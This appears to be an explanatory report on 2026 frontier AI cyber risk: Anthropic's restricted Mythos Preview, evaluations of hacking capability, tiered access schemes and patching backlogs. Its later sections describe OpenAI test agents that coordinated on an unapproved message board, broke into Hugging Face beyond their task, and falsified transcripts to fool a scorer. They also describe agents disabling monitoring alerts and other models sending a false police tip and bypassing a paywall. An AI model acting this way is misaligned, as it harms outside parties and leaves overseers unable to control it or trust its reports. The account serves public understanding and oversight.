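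Outsiders can only partly check such judgements. A *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, notes that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. An outside group cannot easily repeat a trial that needs specialist graders and dozens of hours of volunteers' time. Anthropic also keeps some thresholds and results secret because they could help an attacker, and it shares the full assessment only with its testing partners.

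## Early access for defenders: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The company feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had anything similar.

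Filters like those on Claude Opus 4 work less well for cybersecurity. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to grow a dangerous virus, but a company testing its own defences asks for the same things as an intruder, namely a weakness and proof that someone can exploit it. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing who could use Mythos Preview. The decision was voluntary, covered one company's model and took effect immediately. But because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, the restriction also kept it from people outside the programme who wanted it for unrelated work, such as novelists and accountants.

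### Who got the model

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million each, and pledged $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

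While the partners searched their own software, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found to their maintainers, who are often volunteers.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported a new total of about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*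 (2026).

### What AISI's tests found

One of AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real intrusion needs dozens of steps in the right order.

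AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it.

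With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the Cooling Tower result also suggests improvement.

Nobody watched the simulated networks for intruders, common defensive tools were missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

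A 30% success rate is more worrying on a neglected network than on a monitored one. At the launch price, an attempt using AISI's full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. An attacker could pay for several attempts on a neglected network, but on a monitored one, the first failure might alert the defenders.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the tasks almost six times as long after a year instead of nearly three times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

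AISI can't tell by how much, because the two models solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set. Only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

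### Was the danger exaggerated?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The model matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, was struck by how little evidence Anthropic offered at the launch and wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing.

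Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections that billions of devices use, and then built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

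Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. AISI's results are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did so equally often, and the later version did so twice as often. However, Epoch AI's two ranges overlap, so the size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

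The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, but only one proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, so there was probably little left to find.

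The calm after GPT-5.5's release does not prove much, because Epoch AI was writing only seven weeks later and OpenAI had released the model with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's warning seems justified for exploiting vulnerabilities but unproven for finding them.

If so, Glasswing did more to keep a new ability from attackers than to give one to defenders, who could already find many flaws with generally available models. Defenders mainly gained proof, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms save the people who check the reports a lot of time.

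### Vetting the user instead

OpenAI released its model and vetted the people who wanted fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. A smaller group, including people authorised to test critical systems by attacking them, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI designed this version to refuse fewer requests, not to be much more capable.

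OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a flaw that was already public. The standard model refuses to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live website too. The safeguards for verified defenders still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login, because a criminal who stole an account would get the same privileges.

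Releasing the model with safeguards reaches far more defenders than withholding it, and ordinary users lose much less. But attackers can also obtain the model and look for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic argued in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release.

Anthropic repeated the point on 2 June. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its new safeguards were robust enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched that day for Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes riskier requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer.

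There is a fair explanation for Anthropic's change of mind within a week. On 2 June it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but those on Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. They sent questions about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's early figures, they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. Anthropic later had to suspend both models for a time under a US export-control directive.

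The public went without a model of this class for nine weeks. In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's design by merging Glasswing with its existing scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most security work, which seriously hinders anyone in that profession who has not applied. Todd describes the new tiers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. "Defense Access" covers tasks such as investigating intrusions and confirming flaws. "Red Team Access" adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and "Specialized Access" is for testing power grids, flight systems and interbank payments.

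Anthropic tested these boundaries on simulated multistage attacks. With the public version, its safeguards blocked every attempt at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34 of 50, the same rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise, protection against a dishonest member depends on vetting, which takes a few weeks, and on later monitoring.

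### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Outsiders can't see most of the repair work. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and some partners clearly fixed what they found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, more than 33,000 of them serious. Todd notes that this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, fewer than half of whom said how many flaws they had patched.

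Results for open-source software are easier to check because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the 2 November version. By then, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws, of which 7,349 were listed in the ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, 193 were waiting to be reported, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws.

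The 4% figure is too low. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) for the same work shows that maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, that VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". About 400 patched flaws must therefore still be listed in the ledger as reported, not fixed. Garrity (2026) had noticed the mismatch himself in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and wondered whether anyone had reviewed the ledger properly.

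The table compares the two counts over time. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on the security site Openwall (2026). The September total of reports is the sum of the ledger entries marked reported or fixed.

| 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched (dashboard) | Share patched | Marked fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | No figure |
| Early September | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% | 202 |
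| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 217 |

By Anthropic's count, maintainers patched about 208 flaws in the period when VulnCheck found 15. The share patched still fell because the number of reports more than doubled. Maintainers had had little time to patch many of the newest flaws. If all 629 patches went to flaws reported by September, maintainers had fixed roughly 27% of those, and the real share is probably lower.

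Some of the reports also describe flaws that do not exist. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, assessed 25 of 34 such reports in the autumn and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. If half of the unchecked reports were false alarms, maintainers would have patched about 18% of the real flaws. The share depends on assumptions like these, but under all of them most of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

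VulnCheck also argues against the alarm, because it found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. That is good news, but attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. Anthropic described the danger of what attackers could do if they had the model themselves, which this count does not measure.

### Why repair is the bottleneck

Before a maintainer can start fixing a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to do this. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. VulnCheck doubts that rate because Anthropic has withdrawn many entries or marked them as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates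 and real bugs that a maintainer will not fix. A high rate therefore means that few of the reported bugs are false, but a maintainer may still have no use for a report.

Maintainers also need to know which reports are urgent, and severity ratings don't help with that when almost every report is rated high or critical. In Garrity's September comparison of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's earlier view that Mythos Preview was better than older models at judging severity.

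After that, someone has to write the patch. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. These maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Since late October curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported in public, because it receives so many reports. Delay also wastes effort, because someone may fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. By September Garrity had found 18 such cases.

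In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that sends unchecked results to open-source projects that ask for them. By then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers who use the scanner get reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which leaves out the projects struggling most to fix them.

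A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once its maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. A released patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release.

Organisations fix flaws faster when they own the code and employ the people who maintain it. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Verifying flaws before reporting them also helps. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws reported by Cornelißen's small scanning service, which checks each one first.

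This suggests that Glasswing misallocated its funding, at least for open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and only $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits can also pay for repairs, since many partners have the model write patches, but they do not give volunteers more time to review those patches. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and announced further help for open-source projects and critical infrastructure.

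### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI had a roughly comparable model within about two weeks, but OpenAI also had safeguards and could watch for misuse. The more important deadline is the release of a similarly capable open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. That release would probably come within a year if Bengio and colleagues' estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones still holds. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

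The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, evaluated several DeepSeek models. They trailed the best American models, particularly at software engineering and security tasks, and were easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

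An open-weight model that is nine months behind the leaders reaches the level of Mythos Preview nine months after Mythos Preview did, however far ahead the leaders are by then. The lag can sound more reassuring when measured by task length. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the open-weight model can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader's. AISLE's claim suggests that the lag may be shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

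Repairs have been much slower. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day, which left about 4,450 open. At that rate, fixing the rest would take nearly four years, or about two and a half years if half of the unchecked reports were false alarms. The rate may well improve, but Anthropic has tens of thousands of suspected flaws that it has not yet reported.

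In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating this interval as an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a dangerous ability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls quickly until many others can afford it. Keeping the ability scarce after that would require increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner argued that governments and companies should build defences before it spreads. For software, that means paying people to check and repair code, installing patches faster, and replacing systems that nobody can patch.

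This has much in common with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, but it gives early warning a larger role. A buffer is useful only if people know it has started, and Glasswing announced that clearly. Withholding Mythos Preview also kept the buffer from ending immediately, as it would have if Anthropic had released the model without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic could not make the buffer much longer, because its end depends mostly on how fast rivals progress and what they choose to publish.

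### Who gets the head start

Restricted access favours large firms and wealthy countries. The first partners included several of the world's most valuable companies and the largest American bank. The security company SecurityPal (2026) argues that big firms became meaningfully faster at fixing their own code while volunteer projects fell behind. SecurityPal has a commercial interest in this argument, but the repair figures support it. India is the only country the Free Press Journal names in the June expansion that is not wealthy.

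The best defence of Anthropic's choice of partners is that they maintain widely used software. A repair to Firefox or Linux protects a clinic in Malawi as well as a bank in New York, if the clinic installs it. With only a few dozen places, it made sense to begin with the code that most people depend on. But these repairs do not protect software that an organisation has written for itself, or old equipment that no longer receives updates. A hospital or water company outside the programme had to rely on weaker models to search its own systems.

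Smaller organisations have had a better chance of getting access since October. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities, open-source maintainers and independent researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. The least restricted tier is harder to enter because Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. A power company abroad that wants to test its grid with the strongest tools therefore needs an American company's approval and probably the US government's goodwill. In June, about 200 organisations had access to the most advanced tools, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it.

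## Agents that attacked outside systems: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic had limited the danger from Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it. That approach would not have protected Hugging Face, because only a few OpenAI employees had access to the main model behind the attack.

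Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts that appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied a longer technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

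### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, flags retrieved any other way would not count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it had turned off some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use.

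About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody could exploit 30 to 40% of the programs through the intended weakness, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and agents began using it as a message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there.

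Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

### What the agents were after

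In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, and would fail any that had cheated.

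OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain false records of what an agent did, all of them small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer and never mentioned deceiving people. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but the false records are still a concern for oversight because people rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have done.

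Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents were pursuing a passing grade by extreme means, and many treated a message from another agent as permission. Nothing in either account suggests hostility to people.

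### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
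| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the software service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged agent activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
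| 20 July | OpenAI matched its evidence with Hugging Face's | It told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found the break-in at Hugging Face six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and only because agents were also breaking into OpenAI. Hugging Face would probably have traced the break-in to OpenAI anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

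The response to the June alert is the hardest to excuse. The detection tool worked and the staff understood roughly what was happening, but they let the test continue. Better detection would not have helped unless someone had the authority and willingness to stop the test.

### The damage

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys for other company systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers.

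The agents also used four accounts on four other services, with login details already exposed online, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Estimates of the attack's length range from two and a half days in California's lawsuit to five days from Hugging Face, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt.

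### Before any release

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model would not have covered this incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove it. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 also took effect at release, and most of them applied to customers' use of the model. A coalition of states seems to have overlooked the difference between released and unreleased models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one OpenAI "released" in July.

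A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the attack either, since the agents carried it out during such a test. The behaviour had started earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

This is a problem for supporters of model-level rules, who want developers to test for dangerous abilities. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to remove the safeguards that stop it from hacking, and the test becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. The tests are still worth running, because without them a company's customers would discover these abilities before the company did. But a rule that requires the tests should also cover how developers run them, including who monitors them and who can stop them.

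Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models within the company, has similar risks. Staff may use a model for months before the public does, often giving it access to the company's code and computers. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. By then OpenAI had spent more than two months strengthening its monitoring.

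### Milder incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five developers on 12 November, describes several incidents taken from news reports. One Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.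 The groups also allege that companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events.

Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how serious each event was, because getting past a paywall and taking over a company's servers could each count as one event. "Loss of control" also has a looser meaning in these lawsuits than in the *International AI Safety Report*, since OpenAI regained control within days.

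Still, the incidents make it harder to blame one badly run test. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. Weak supervision seems to be common too. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

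### A warning shot or a security failure?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It partly blames its own training. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI had also taught agents to work together on shared tasks, and it thinks this carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

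Amodei is more worried about the next such group of agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if models improve without better safeguards. He gives no calculation for the dates. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about two and a half times as long in 6 months and six times as long in 12. That is a large increase, but nobody has shown that it is enough to take over the internet, and he also assumes that developers won't fix the misalignment in the meantime.

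Others see an ordinary security failure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly argues for separating what the models did from what the system around them allowed. On this view, OpenAI set impossible tasks for agents it had trained to hack and never give up, gave them a shared service with a route to the internet, and didn't monitor them closely enough.

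That security failure explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. An agent that stayed on its task would not have done so even if nothing had kept it contained. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so keeping every program up to date would not have been enough. But the security failure is easier to fix than the agents' behavior, and fixing it would have given a developer time to work on that behavior.

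### What evidence would decide it

OpenAI found that the same model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when it has normal safeguards, meaning the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results favour the ordinary explanation, since OpenAI already had the missing protections in some form. The monitoring estimate is less impressive, however, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and an alert in June had not stopped the test.

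The reverse experiment would keep the weak sandbox and change the model. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Retrained models could be tested in a deliberately leaky copy of the old environment, with only simulated companies to attack. If they still broke out, better sandboxes would not be enough. There is already some evidence from a different model. On 19 July, agents running on a second unreleased model, with different final training, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one model, though both came from the same company.

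Amodei's prediction also depends on whether such agents would do something much worse if it helped them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this or how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. The existing evidence is mixed. In one exchange, agents that were already hacking servers rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because they considered it manipulative. Hugging Face's defenders also stopped the intruders within days, but the agents got far before then, in what was in some ways a harder test than AISI's undefended networks. If no catastrophe has occurred by September 2027, that will not show that Amodei was wrong, because developers will have spent the year trying to prevent one.

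Outsiders would need more access to answer these questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The August investigation was much more limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigators couldn't run the main model. There was so much material that they had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.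 The basic facts seem solid because OpenAI and Hugging Face found much of the same evidence independently, but the account of motives deserves more caution.

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should make companies accept investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of US air-crash investigators. Amodei prefers giving outside evaluators continuing access before anything goes wrong.

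### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes off from the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all use and further training of the main model. It missed one related version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it linked the attack to its agents, and gave the company access to its models for defensive work. It also reported the flaws in the software service to the vendor. By 28 July it was notifying the owners of the other services whose accounts the agents had used.

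The August report announced more lasting changes. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, provided that people follow it when a pause would be expensive. OpenAI also paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

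These measures were voluntary and applied only to OpenAI. They took research time and engineering work from the company but barely affected customers, who may have to wait longer for new models. Safeguards on testing burden users less than the filters and access limits in the earlier cases, which inconvenienced biologists and security professionals who had done nothing wrong.

### California's lawsuit

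California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, four months after the attack, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms.

The suit relies on two general legal duties. The first comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is the duty not to create a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The nuisance claim may matter more for future cases, because it seems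 to apply to the testing itself, whatever a company has promised.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic partly support his first point, and the advocacy groups' suit names five developers. But milder incidents at other companies do little to answer the charge that OpenAI's own staff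 saw the warning signs in May and June.

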